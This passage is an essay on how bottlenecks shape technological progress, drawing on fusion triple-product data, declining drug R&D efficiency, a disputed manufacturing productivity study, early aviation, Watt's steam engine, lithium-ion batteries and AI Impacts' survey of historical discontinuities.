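Fusion needs a plasma that is dense, hot and well confined, and it can be impossible to improve one of these alone. In 2018 the Canadian company General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma to nearly 200 times its starting density. Compressing a gas normally heats it, but this plasma was poorly confined. Its electrons lost their heat in about 50 millionths of a second, while the compression took 139 millionths, so the temperature of the nuclei rose only from 0.60 to 0.63 keV.

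### Forty thousand times better, then a stall

Wurzel and Hsu collected published results from fusion experiments since the 1950s. The table shows some of their figures for tokamaks, all measured or projected at the centre of the plasma.

| Machine | Year | Temperature (keV) | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
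| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.052 | 1.2 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| JET, Britain | 1997 | 28 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 4.7 |
| JET, Britain | 2023 | 7 | 9 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| SPARC, United States | 2027 (planned) | 20 | 40 | 0.77 | 62 |
| ITER, France | 2039 (planned) | 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 74 |

Between 1969 and 1995, the fusion triple product (density × temperature × confinement time) rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Temperature rose more than 140-fold and confinement time more than 90-fold, but density only tripled. In 1984, Alcator C had a better combination of density and confinement time than any later tokamak experiment in the compilation, but its plasma was far too cool.

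Fusion requires plasma density, temperature and confinement time to be high together, yet the product of the three grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip. A capability with several parts therefore doesn't always advance slowly by every measure. But fusion supplied no electricity to utilities in 1969 or in 1995, so progress looked fast when measured by the combined value of the three quantities and slow when measured by the electricity delivered.

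As of Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, no tokamak had beaten TFTR's triple product in 30 years. Even that record overstates TFTR's performance, because much of it came from a temperature above 40 keV, which is hotter than is useful. JET had a lower triple product in 1997, but its fusion output was about 67% of the heating power that went in, which is still the best ratio for a tokamak.

Much of the stall seems to have come from problems of money and organisation, which an engineer's list of parts might well leave out, rather than from the three quantities obstructing one another. Confinement improves with the size of the machine and the strength of its magnets, and the tokamaks of the 1980s were too small and their magnets too weak to go much further. The obvious next step was ITER, a huge international project that has been repeatedly delayed. JET's later experiments were meant to test longer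 pulses and ways of running ITER, not to set records for the triple product. In 2023 one of them produced 69 megajoules, the most fusion energy from any single experiment up to then.

SPARC is an attempt to avoid the need for a very large machine by using much stronger superconducting magnets. Its designers expect a plasma four times as dense as ITER's but with about a fifth of the confinement time, which would give a similar triple product. If it works, improving one part will have made most of the bulk of a much larger machine unnecessary.

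### Beyond the triple product

Laser fusion was the first to pass break-even. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California produced 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered to the target, and in April 2025 it produced 4.13 times as much. The triple product had guided the field for decades, but Wurzel and Hsu stop using it for NIF once the fuel ignites. In NIF's best experiments the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner, so the triple product falls even though the energy output rises.

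The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is still far from working as a power station. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver about 2 to the target, so even the record fusion yield, set in 2025, was only around 3% of the electricity used. NIF also fires about once a day at most, whereas a laser power plant would probably have to fire several times a second.

Both kinds of plant would also need parts that played little role in setting today's records. One is a tritium supply. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. Nobody has yet run a full system for doing this on a fusion machine. The inner wall must survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and the plant must remove waste heat and run reliably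 enough to pay for itself. Few of these parts have customers outside fusion, and engineers can't fully test some of them until they have a plasma that burns for long periods.

Work on the plasma itself continues. Researchers have known since 1982 that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat better once the heating power is high enough, but they couldn't reliably predict how much power this takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a Swiss model that now predicts this reliably. *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak has also reached its highest plasma pressure so far. Pressure is density times temperature, which are two of the three factors in the triple product.

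Investors and companies are optimistic. Banks (2026), in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, reports that about 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s. Commercial electricity cannot arrive until the plasma, tritium, walls and every other part are ready, and the long record of the triple product helps predict only when the plasma will be ready.

### Better tools and dearer drugs

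In drug discovery, several parts improved while the whole got worse. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

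Over the same decades, the industry's tools became vastly better. Scannell and colleagues give several examples:

- Sequencing DNA became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.
- A chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s as at the start of the 1980s.
- The cost of screening a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

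Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016) offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. Before testing a compound on people, researchers test it on a disease model, such as a dish of cells or a sick mouse. The model's predictive validity is the correlation between how well compounds do in the model and how well they do in patients. Scannell and Bosley calculated that a change of 0.1 in this correlation can matter as much as a tenfold, or sometimes a hundredfold, change in the number of compounds a company can test.

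A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the true worth of compounds follows a bell curve, and a company develops whichever one scores best in its model. The expected worth of that compound is

Expected worth = validity × expected top score

with both worth and score measured in standard deviations above the average. The top score among 1,000 compounds is about 3.2 on average. Among 10,000 it is only 3.9, because each further increase in numbers adds less. With a validity of 0.5, testing ten times as many compounds therefore raises the expected worth of the winner from 1.6 to 1.9. Raising the validity to 0.6 would do the same without testing a single extra compound. And 1,000 compounds in a model with a validity of 0.5 beat a million in a model with a validity of 0.3.

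A poor model also delays failures until human trials, the most expensive stage. About nine in ten drugs that enter these trials never reach the market. Cheap screening produces more candidates, but it saves little money if most of them don't work in people.

This explains why better tools helped so little, but drugs per dollar also fell, so something must have got worse. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the disease models did. A disease with a good model soon has good drugs, and companies then lose interest in both the disease and its model. Bacterial infections are the clearest case, since an antibiotic attacks much the same bacteria in a mouse as in a person. The diseases left over, such as Alzheimer's, tend to have poor models, so the field's own success would leave it with worse models to work with.

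The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody measured the validity of most disease models in the past. In 2012, Scannell had given other reasons for the decline. A new drug must improve on a growing number of effective older drugs, many of which are now cheap, and regulators have become more cautious. Either change would make drugs more expensive to develop even if disease models had not become less valid.

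Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. The US Food and Drug Administration approved about 50 new drugs a year from 2018 to 2024, roughly twice its average in the 2000s, though research spending also grew.

Better prediction is probably part of the reason drug approvals have risen. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic data linked its target to the disease. Because this evidence comes from people, it avoids some of the weaknesses of mouse models. It also depends on cheap sequencing, so progress in sequencing, which had been far ahead, may have begun to help prediction, which lagged. But companies have also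 moved towards cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators often accept smaller trials, and this raises the number of approvals even if the models don't improve.

For decades, drug discovery was arguably held back mainly by the difficulty of predicting which drugs would work in people. Chemistry and sequencing were already excellent, but progress was still slow because prediction was hard to improve. Improving it may also have been a poor investment, since a company that develops a mouse model that better predicts human responses can find it difficult to stop its rivals from benefiting.

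### A test across manufacturing

Fusion and drug discovery are well known partly because they have disappointed people, so we can't judge from them how common the pattern is. Acemoglu and colleagues studied manufacturing as a whole. In their model, an industry's chance of innovating depends on its suppliers' technology and falls when that technology is uneven across suppliers.

They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that its workers, machines, energy and materials don't account for. Their main data cover 462 American manufacturing industries in six five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. For each industry, they calculated how fast its suppliers' productivity had grown on average and how much that growth varied between suppliers, counting the largest suppliers most. They then estimated

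Industry's growth = 0.810 × (suppliers' average growth) − 0.744 × (variance of suppliers' growth)

along with an adjustment for each period. The standard error of the second coefficient is 0.121, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

Suppose all of one industry's suppliers become 15% more productive over five years, while a second industry buys half its inputs from suppliers that improve by 30% and half from suppliers that don't improve at all. Average supplier growth is the same, but its variance is 0.0225 for the second industry, and the estimate implies that this industry's own productivity will grow by about 1.7 percentage points less. Unevenness explains only a small part of why some industries grow faster than others. Adding it to the equation raises the share of variation explained from 10.8% to 13.3%.

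Productivity growth became more uneven across manufacturing over the period, mainly because productivity in computers and semiconductors grew faster than in everything else. The variance was about 0.002 before the mid-1970s and later rose to about 0.006. Suppliers that fell behind included makers of basic chemicals, turbine generators and pharmaceuticals. The industries most held back by uneven progress among their suppliers included surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves.

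Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown at 6.5% instead of 3.3% in 1997–2007. The higher rate would have been close to that of the two previous decades. They call these estimates suggestive and "far from definitive".

Several of their checks support the link. A common shock could hit an American industry and its suppliers together, so they also predicted American suppliers' growth from growth in the same industries in Britain, France and Germany, and got a similar result. If some lasting trait of the industry were responsible, future unevenness among suppliers might also predict slower growth today, but it didn't. The coefficient was also negative (−0.820) across nine countries.

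The evidence from patents is less convincing. Fields whose patents cite unevenly growing fields produced fewer new patents, as the theory predicts. But without the patent class that includes computing, the coefficient shrank from −0.959 to −0.102, too small to distinguish from zero. The productivity result holds without computers and electronics, though with a much larger margin of error.

The variance is also a rough measure of imbalance. It captures differences in productivity growth rather than productivity level, because economists have no good way to compare the level in chemicals with that in computers. The variance therefore rises both when a lagging supplier suddenly catches up and when a leading one pulls further ahead. The bottleneck theory predicts opposite effects in these two cases, since catching up should help the customer. The study partly addresses this by accounting for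 suppliers' growth over the previous five years, which changes the result little.

Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap, the equation implies that once a supplier's growth is about 54 percentage points above the average over five years, any further gain slows its customers down. In the model itself, however, a better input always helps. The variance only approximates the model, and it is least accurate for industries that grow much faster than average, such as computers, which contribute most to the result.

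### The same test with other data

In *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, John Fernald and Eugenio Piga (2023) repeat the original paper's analysis with productivity data they consider better, though the data divide the economy into fewer industries. The effect changes sign, and they report that uneven innovation among suppliers is "if anything, good for growth". They call the harmful effect an intriguing conjecture rather than a proven fact.

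They also object that the original data look very different from other productivity data, which show growth slowing after the early 1970s, speeding up in the mid-1990s and slowing again in the mid-2000s. The bottleneck study doesn't explain these turning points. The speed-up is particularly hard to explain, because it came while computers were advancing much faster than other industries. Most of the latest slowdown came after 2007, when the study's data end. In the private sector as a whole, productivity grew by 0.84% a year from 1987 to 2004 and by 0.32% a year from 2004 to 2021 (Young 2025, *Dark Matter*).

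Fernald and Piga found anomalies in how the original study's data divide an industry's costs among its inputs, but correcting them made the harmful effect look stronger, if anything. Acemoglu and colleagues made a correction that Fernald had proposed and found much the same results as before.

Having fewer industries could explain part of the change of sign. If a dataset combines computers with electronic connectors, one of the laggards in the study, the imbalance between them is averaged out. But it can't explain all of the change, because Acemoglu and colleagues' own international data have only 30 industries per country and still show a harmful effect. They report that the American result also holds when they group the industries into the same 30. The disagreement may therefore come more from how each dataset measures productivity.

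Productivity growth is difficult to measure, especially where computers are involved. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) find that a few computer-related industries account for nearly all measured productivity growth in American manufacturing since 1987. They argue that official price data miss many improvements in quality. In a 2026 version, Atalay and colleagues estimate that the statistics understate annual productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points in durable goods and by 0.3 in other manufactured goods. If the missing improvements are in industries that seem to lag, suppliers have progressed more evenly than the data suggest.

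Young finds an error in the opposite direction, with statistics that overstate what industries achieve with computer and electronic inputs. If statisticians overstate a supplier's output, they also overstate how much its customers are buying, which makes the customers look less productive than they are. Consistent with this, Young finds slower measured growth in industries whose suppliers use a lot of computing. An industry with one supplier that seems to do exceptionally well could therefore look slow for purely statistical reasons, and it would also have a high supplier variance. This might explain part of the −0.744, though Young doesn't test that.

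### Settling the dispute

The quickest way to narrow the disagreement would be to group the 462 industries into exactly the categories that Fernald and Piga used and run the test again, changing nothing else. If the harmful effect disappears, the broad categories are hiding it. If it remains, the disagreement comes from the productivity figures, and the next step would be to find out which industries' figures differ most.

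Data on individual firms would help more. Acemoglu and colleagues propose using records of which firms buy from which, and they suspect that the links would look even stronger at that level. The best evidence would come from sudden changes at one supplier that are unrelated to its customers. If the theory is right, a breakthrough by a lagging supplier will speed up its customers much more than an equally large one by a leading supplier. If both help equally, the inputs aren't strong complements.

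The study also predicts that productivity across the whole economy will rise sharply once the lagging industries speed up, a prediction it calls "perhaps even rash". It gives no date, so a long wait can't refute the prediction. A boom alone wouldn't confirm it either, because productivity might rise everywhere for some other reason. A fair test would require naming the lagging industries and their main customers in advance. If basic chemicals and turbine generators improved quickly, and the industries that depend on them most didn't then improve faster than the rest, that would be evidence against the theory.

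## Which bottlenecks, once overcome, released rapid progress?

People seldom identify the part holding a technology back before somebody fixes it. Wilbur Wright did so for powered flight in 1901, two years before he and his brother Orville flew. Their aeroplane, James Watt's steam engine and the lithium-ion battery are standard examples of technologies that advanced rapidly once a single missing part arrived. For each, we can ask which parts really were ready, what fixed the last one, how fast the technology then improved and what held it back next.

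### Wings, power and control

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) divided the difficulties of flight into three classes: building wings that lift, producing and applying enough power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought inventors had largely dealt with wings and power. He said "the age of flying machines will have arrived" once they can also balance and steer.

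Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced the lecture, gave figures for engine weight. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901, steam engines weighed as little as 10 pounds per horsepower, and petrol engines 12½ to 15. The weight per horsepower of the lightest steam engines had therefore halved about every six years.

In 1894 Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, tested wings and power together by running a four-ton biplane with two 180-horsepower steam engines along a track in England. It rose several inches, broke through its guard rails and crashed, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. Wright concluded that Maxim had enough lift and power but couldn't balance or steer.

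The German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who balanced his gliders by swinging his body, made about 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896. Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, roughly ten seconds at a time. A cyclist with that little practice would not be ready to ride through a crowded street. Wright thought the problem of balance had remained unsolved mainly because nobody could get enough practice.

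He also explained why decades of progress in engines had produced so little visible progress in flight. A boat that does 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still do 4 miles an hour with one horsepower. But if a flying machine needs 1,000 horsepower to fly at 50 miles an hour, it can't fly at all with less than 500, because its wings won't support it below 25 miles an hour. Each improvement in engines therefore made ships faster, but aircraft couldn't fly until their engines were powerful enough to keep them in the air.

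### What the lecture missed

The lecture itself contained evidence that the wings weren't ready. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. Wright suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the standard figure for air pressure was at least 20% too high, and that Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing was nearly 50% too high. Because lift rises with the square of the wind speed, these three errors together would leave about 42% of the calculated lift. Putting one wing above the other reduced lift a little further. No single error was large enough to explain the shortfall, but their effects multiplied, like the tasks in Kremer's model.

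In autumn 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and measured the lift of dozens of miniature wings. They replaced the standard air-pressure coefficient of 0.005, which engineers had trusted for nearly 150 years, with 0.0033. Their 1902 glider had about the same wing area as the previous one, but its wings were longer and narrower, spanning 32 feet instead of 22. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides in it in autumn 1902, the longest over 622 feet, according to Renstrom's chronology *Wilbur & Orville Wright* (2003).

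The brothers had expected to borrow propeller theory from shipbuilders, but marine engineers had only rules of thumb, as Wright and Wright recall in *The Early History of the Airplane*. After months of argument, the brothers worked out a theory themselves. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's had. This was equivalent to adding about four horsepower to their 12-horsepower engine.

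Engine technology was closer to ready, but the Wright brothers couldn't buy a suitable engine. They asked manufacturers for one that produced 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most were too busy, and the brothers didn't trust the power rating of the one engine they were offered. They designed their own, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, had it running on the test block within six weeks. Its output settled at about 12 horsepower. If it met the 200-pound limit, it weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower, slightly worse than the petrol engines Chanute had described in 1901. The brothers used the extra power to carry stronger, heavier wings.

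Controlling an aircraft turned out to involve several problems. In 1899 Wilbur Wright worked out how to balance a machine from side to side by twisting its wings so that one side lifted more than the other. But in 1901 he found that the side with more lift also met more air resistance and slowed down, which could swing the glider the wrong way in a turn. The brothers fixed this in October 1902 with a movable rudder that turned as the wings twisted.

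Control did lag, as Wright said, but he was wrong to call everything else minor. Wings and propellers also fell short in 1901, and they looked ready only because nobody had measured them well. Culick (2003) similarly judges in *The Wright Brothers* that much of the basic knowledge seemed to be available by 1900, but more was missing than most people appreciated.

In the end, the date of the first flight depended on two tubular steel propeller shafts. The machine was complete except for its propellers on 4 November 1903. The shafts broke the next day, and one cracked again after a repair. Orville went back to Dayton to make stronger ones and returned on 11 December.

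### From 59 seconds to eight hours

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* calls the machine a rough draft, and possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly.

The table lists the longest flights from then on. The figures up to 1905 come from Renstrom, and those for 1908 and 1909 come from *Early Flight Records* in Grace's Guide. The 1910 figures are official records from the FAI, the international body that certifies aviation records.

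| Date | Pilot | Distance | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | Wilbur Wright | 0.26 km | 59 seconds |
| 9 November 1904 | Wilbur Wright | 4.4 km | 5 minutes |
| 5 October 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 39 km | 39 minutes |
| 31 December 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 125 km | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 27 August 1909 | Henri Farman | 180 km | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| 3 November 1909 | Henri Farman | 234 km | 4 hours 18 minutes |
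| 18 December 1910 | Henri Farman | not given | 8 hours 12 minutes |
| 30 December 1910 | Maurice Tabuteau | 585 km | not given |

The longest time in the air rose 40-fold in the first 22 months, doubling about every four months. Over the next five years it doubled about every 17 months.

The Wright brothers' progress in 1905 is a clear example of how removing one bottleneck can release rapid gains. In 1904 they had found that their machine sometimes tipped over sideways in a turn, whatever the pilot did. They didn't fully fix this until late September 1905. Between 26 September and 5 October they made flights of 18, 20, 26 and then 39 minutes, and the last covered more distance than all 105 flights of 1904 combined.

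Then the Wright brothers stopped flying for two and a half years because they feared that spectators would copy the machine before they had sold it. Nobody beat their record until September 1908, when Orville stayed up for 57 minutes. Their machine had good control throughout that time, but other builders couldn't see how it worked.

European pilots made rapid progress without full control of their aeroplanes. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew for 21 seconds near Paris in November 1906, with an engine of about 50 horsepower. By September 1908 Léon Delagrange had flown for almost 30 minutes. The European endurance record had risen 85-fold in 22 months, faster than the Wrights' had. Delagrange's aeroplane had no proper means of correcting a roll, so he made wide, flat turns with the rudder and flew in calm weather. Powerful engines and stable designs could evidently make up for some of the missing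 control.

Rapid growth after a first flight may therefore owe much to the threshold that Wright described. Once a machine could get off the ground, its pilot could practise and its builder could see what went wrong. Control mattered more for making an aeroplane useful than for making a long flight. Soon after Wilbur demonstrated banked turns in France in August 1908, European builders adopted ways of controlling roll.

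How rapid the progress looks also depends on the measure. Wilbur averaged 38 miles an hour on his longest flight in 1905, and the speed record in 1910 was still only about 68. Speed depends heavily on the engine, which by then was again the weak part. Wonders of World Aviation's *Every second added to the length of a flight represented progress* lists trouble with fuel feeds, sparking plugs, carburettors and overheating. When Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, one of his greatest fears was that his engine would overheat, and on such flights a well-timed shower of rain was a great help in cooling it.

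Business followed quickly. In August 1909 the United States government bought its first aeroplane, a Wright, for $30,000, and 23 aircraft competed at an international meeting in Reims, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909*.

### Watt's cylinder

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine had pumped water out of British mines since 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it.

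In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which let the cylinder stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769, but his first full-size trial engine, at Kinneil in Scotland, leaked and worked poorly. He didn't have a commercial engine running until March 1776.

The main part missing from Watt's steam engine was an accurately bored cylinder. Newcomen's engine didn't need one, because its operators kept a layer of water on top of the piston to seal the gaps. Watt couldn't do this without cooling the cylinder he was trying to keep hot. Ordinary boring was therefore too inaccurate for his engine, even though it had the same basic shape as Newcomen's.

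The best boring mill available to Watt in the 1760s was one at the Carron ironworks that John Smeaton had designed. Its cutter sat on the end of a long bar with little support, so it sagged and followed any unevenness in the casting. A cylinder 18 inches across could be off by about three-eighths of an inch.

In 1775 John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who had patented a better way of boring cannon the year before, built a mill to bore steam cylinders. A cylinder is open at both ends, so he could run a stiff bar through it, support the bar at each end and move the cutter along it. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling, perhaps a twentieth of an inch. Relative to the cylinder's size, the error had fallen about 20-fold.

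Lack of money also delayed Watt. His first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt in 1773, and Watt spent much of the time between his idea and his first commercial engine surveying canals for a living. Boulton brought capital and skilled workers, and secured an extension of the patent to 1800. Wilkinson's boring mill and Boulton's support arrived within about two years of each other, so we can't tell how much of the eleven-year wait was due to inaccurate boring alone.

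Even Watt's early engines burned roughly a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine for the same work, and perhaps half as much as Smeaton's best. By 1783 Watt's engines had replaced nearly all the Newcomen engines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive.

Elsewhere Watt's engines spread slowly. Boulton and Watt's firm had built about 500 engines by 1800, or about 20 a year, which was only about a fifth of all the steam engines Britain built in the eighteenth century. Fuel had never been the bottleneck for many colliery owners, because they could burn coal too poor to sell. They went on buying Newcomen engines, which were cheaper to build.

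Factories needed an engine that turned a shaft, but Watt's only pulled on a pump rod. He patented a gear to turn the shaft in 1781, an engine that pushed in both directions in 1782, and a linkage to join its piston to the beam in 1784. About 300 of his firm's 500 engines drove machinery.

The next obstacle was partly legal. Watt distrusted high-pressure steam, and his patent discouraged rivals from building other improved engines until it expired in 1800. Engineers in Cornwall then adopted higher pressures and published one another's results. The work their pumping engines did per bushel of coal roughly tripled between 1811 and 1840.

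### The lithium-ion battery

Acemoglu and colleagues use rechargeable batteries as an example of a bottleneck whose removal led to rapid innovation. Lead-acid batteries were heavy, slow to charge and short-lived. Nickel-based batteries could assist the petrol engine in the 1997 Toyota Prius but not replace it. Lithium-ion batteries then made fully electric cars practical, along with drones that inspect buildings and film from the air.

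A rechargeable battery needs a positive electrode, a negative electrode and an electrolyte that carries ions between them, and all three have to survive hundreds of charges together. Stanley Whittingham built a rechargeable lithium battery at Exxon in the 1970s. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found that a positive electrode made of cobalt oxide gave a much higher voltage.

The negative electrode was still dangerous because it was made of lithium metal, which can grow needles during charging that short-circuit the cell. The Canadian company Moli Energy sold phone batteries of this kind and had to recall them in 1989 after a fire. By then, Akira Yoshino in Japan had replaced the metal with a form of carbon that stores lithium ions safely. Sony began selling a battery of this type in 1991.

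Sony's first lithium-ion cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, nearly twice as much as the nickel-cadmium cells then common in portable devices. Good cells now store 250 to 300. After the initial jump, storage per kilogram improved by about 4% a year, which is useful but not rapid.

Price changed far more, from about $7,500 per kilowatt-hour of lithium-ion cells in 1991 to about $180 in 2018, both in 2018 dollars. This average fall of 13% a year came from larger factories, cheaper materials and better cells. By 2025 a complete battery pack cost about $110 per kilowatt-hour.

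At the 1991 price, a 5-watt-hour phone battery would cost about $38 and a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery $450,000. At the 2018 price, the car battery would cost about $11,000. The 1991 breakthrough could therefore help small devices almost at once, but cars needed another 27 years of falling prices.

Batteries also had to become lighter for the energy they stored. General Motors' electric EV1 of 1996 carried over 500 kilograms of lead-acid batteries that stored about 17 kilowatt-hours. The Tesla Roadster of 2008 stored 53 kilowatt-hours in about 450 kilograms of lithium-ion cells and went more than 200 miles on a charge, but it cost around $100,000. Electric cars didn't reach a fifth of new car sales worldwide until 2024.

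The evidence that batteries were the last bottleneck for mobile phones is weaker than it looks. Mobile subscriptions rose from about 11 million in 1990 to over 700 million in 2000, but many of those phones used nickel batteries. The Nokia 3310, which came out in 2000 and became one of the best-selling phones ever, was sold with one. Cheaper handsets and digital networks probably contributed more to this growth than lithium-ion batteries, which made phones thinner and later met the higher power demands of smartphones.

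Small drones needed tiny motion sensors and processors as well as batteries. The sensors and processors became cheap largely because phone makers bought them in huge numbers. Lithium-ion batteries had already been on sale for two decades when camera drones became popular in the early 2010s.

The remaining bottleneck depends on the product. Car buyers now worry about charging points, and the price of battery packs rose in 2022 because lithium and other materials had become scarce. For airliners, the battery is still the bottleneck. Jet fuel holds roughly 45 times as much energy per kilogram as a good cell, and an electric motor's better efficiency makes up only a small part of the difference.

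### What people could have known

Historians tell these three stories because they ended well, and Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples (batteries, the transistor and satellite navigation) are successes too. Historians rarely write about an inventor who fixed what seemed to be the last inadequate part of an invention, then found that it still didn't work or that nobody wanted it. These cases can show that overcoming a bottleneck sometimes releases rapid progress, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

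Hindsight also makes the last bottleneck look more obvious than it was. Maxim believed a light engine was the only important thing missing from flight. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model in 1896 and thought he only had to enlarge it. His full-size machine had an engine four times as powerful as the Wrights', and it fell into the Potomac River nine days before they flew. A forecaster in the 1890s could have found eminent people who named power, size or control as the last problem.

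Wright based his choice on test results that anyone in the audience could have weighed. Maxim's machine had lifted itself off the ground, and Lilienthal had glided well until a gust upset his glider. The brothers also discovered which parts weren't ready by testing them separately wherever they could, with a kite for control, a wind tunnel for wings and a workshop bench for the engine.

In all three cases somebody identified the lagging part in advance. Watt told Roebuck in 1765 that metalwork was the main obstacle to building engines. In 1991 the big American car makers set up a battery consortium with the federal government, and its long-term goals included a price below $100 per kilowatt-hour. Adjusted for inflation, that target is very close to the price of cells in 2018.

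Knowing what the bottleneck was did little to help people predict when it would be overcome. The wait was about 11 years for Watt's cylinder, about 27 for the car makers' price, and two to four for the Wrights. On his way home from the disappointing trials of August 1901, a month before the lecture, Wilbur Wright predicted that nobody would fly in his lifetime, but he flew 28 months later.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe many of the uses of lithium-ion batteries as unforeseen. If nobody in 1985 was trying to build a camera drone, it makes little sense to say that the lack of a suitable battery was holding it back. A stricter count would include only capabilities that people already wanted and had tried to build. Powered flight and the electric car clearly qualify, since inventors had spent decades on both.

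The most useful lesson for a forecaster may be that a part is ready only for a particular level of performance. The Wrights' engine produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds and had dropped to 12 by the end of a minute, which was enough for a flight of 59 seconds. Chanute's figures included an engine's weight but not how long it could run. An engineer in Chicago who asked about running time in 1901 would have found that it was the next bottleneck, several years before pilots began to worry about it over the Channel.

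## How often does technology jump when the last part is fixed?

Finding out how often a technology leaps when its last bottleneck is fixed would require counting leaps across many technologies, not just the famous successes. The closest attempt is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether AI was more likely to advance suddenly or smoothly. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of the tallest structure to the power of explosives.

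### Measuring a jump in years

The group calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years early the new level arrived:

Size of jump = (new level − previous level) / past progress per year − years since the previous level

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so it reached the new level 95 years early. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the values.

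A jump counts as large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress. Because many historical records are patchy, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. The group calls the jumps that did "robust".

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, since one event can move several trends. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

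The size of a jump depends on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

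AI Impacts (2019) explains that its method gives a score of zero to a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once. The method could therefore count the staircase in the cost model, with its long waits and steep drops, as smooth progress.

### The ten events

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten events and suggests causes for most of them.

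| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Unclear |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's choice |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable reached across the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new cable, after years without support |
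| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | An unusual military aim |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A new design theory and a valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics, heavy spending and a threshold |
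| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new family of materials |

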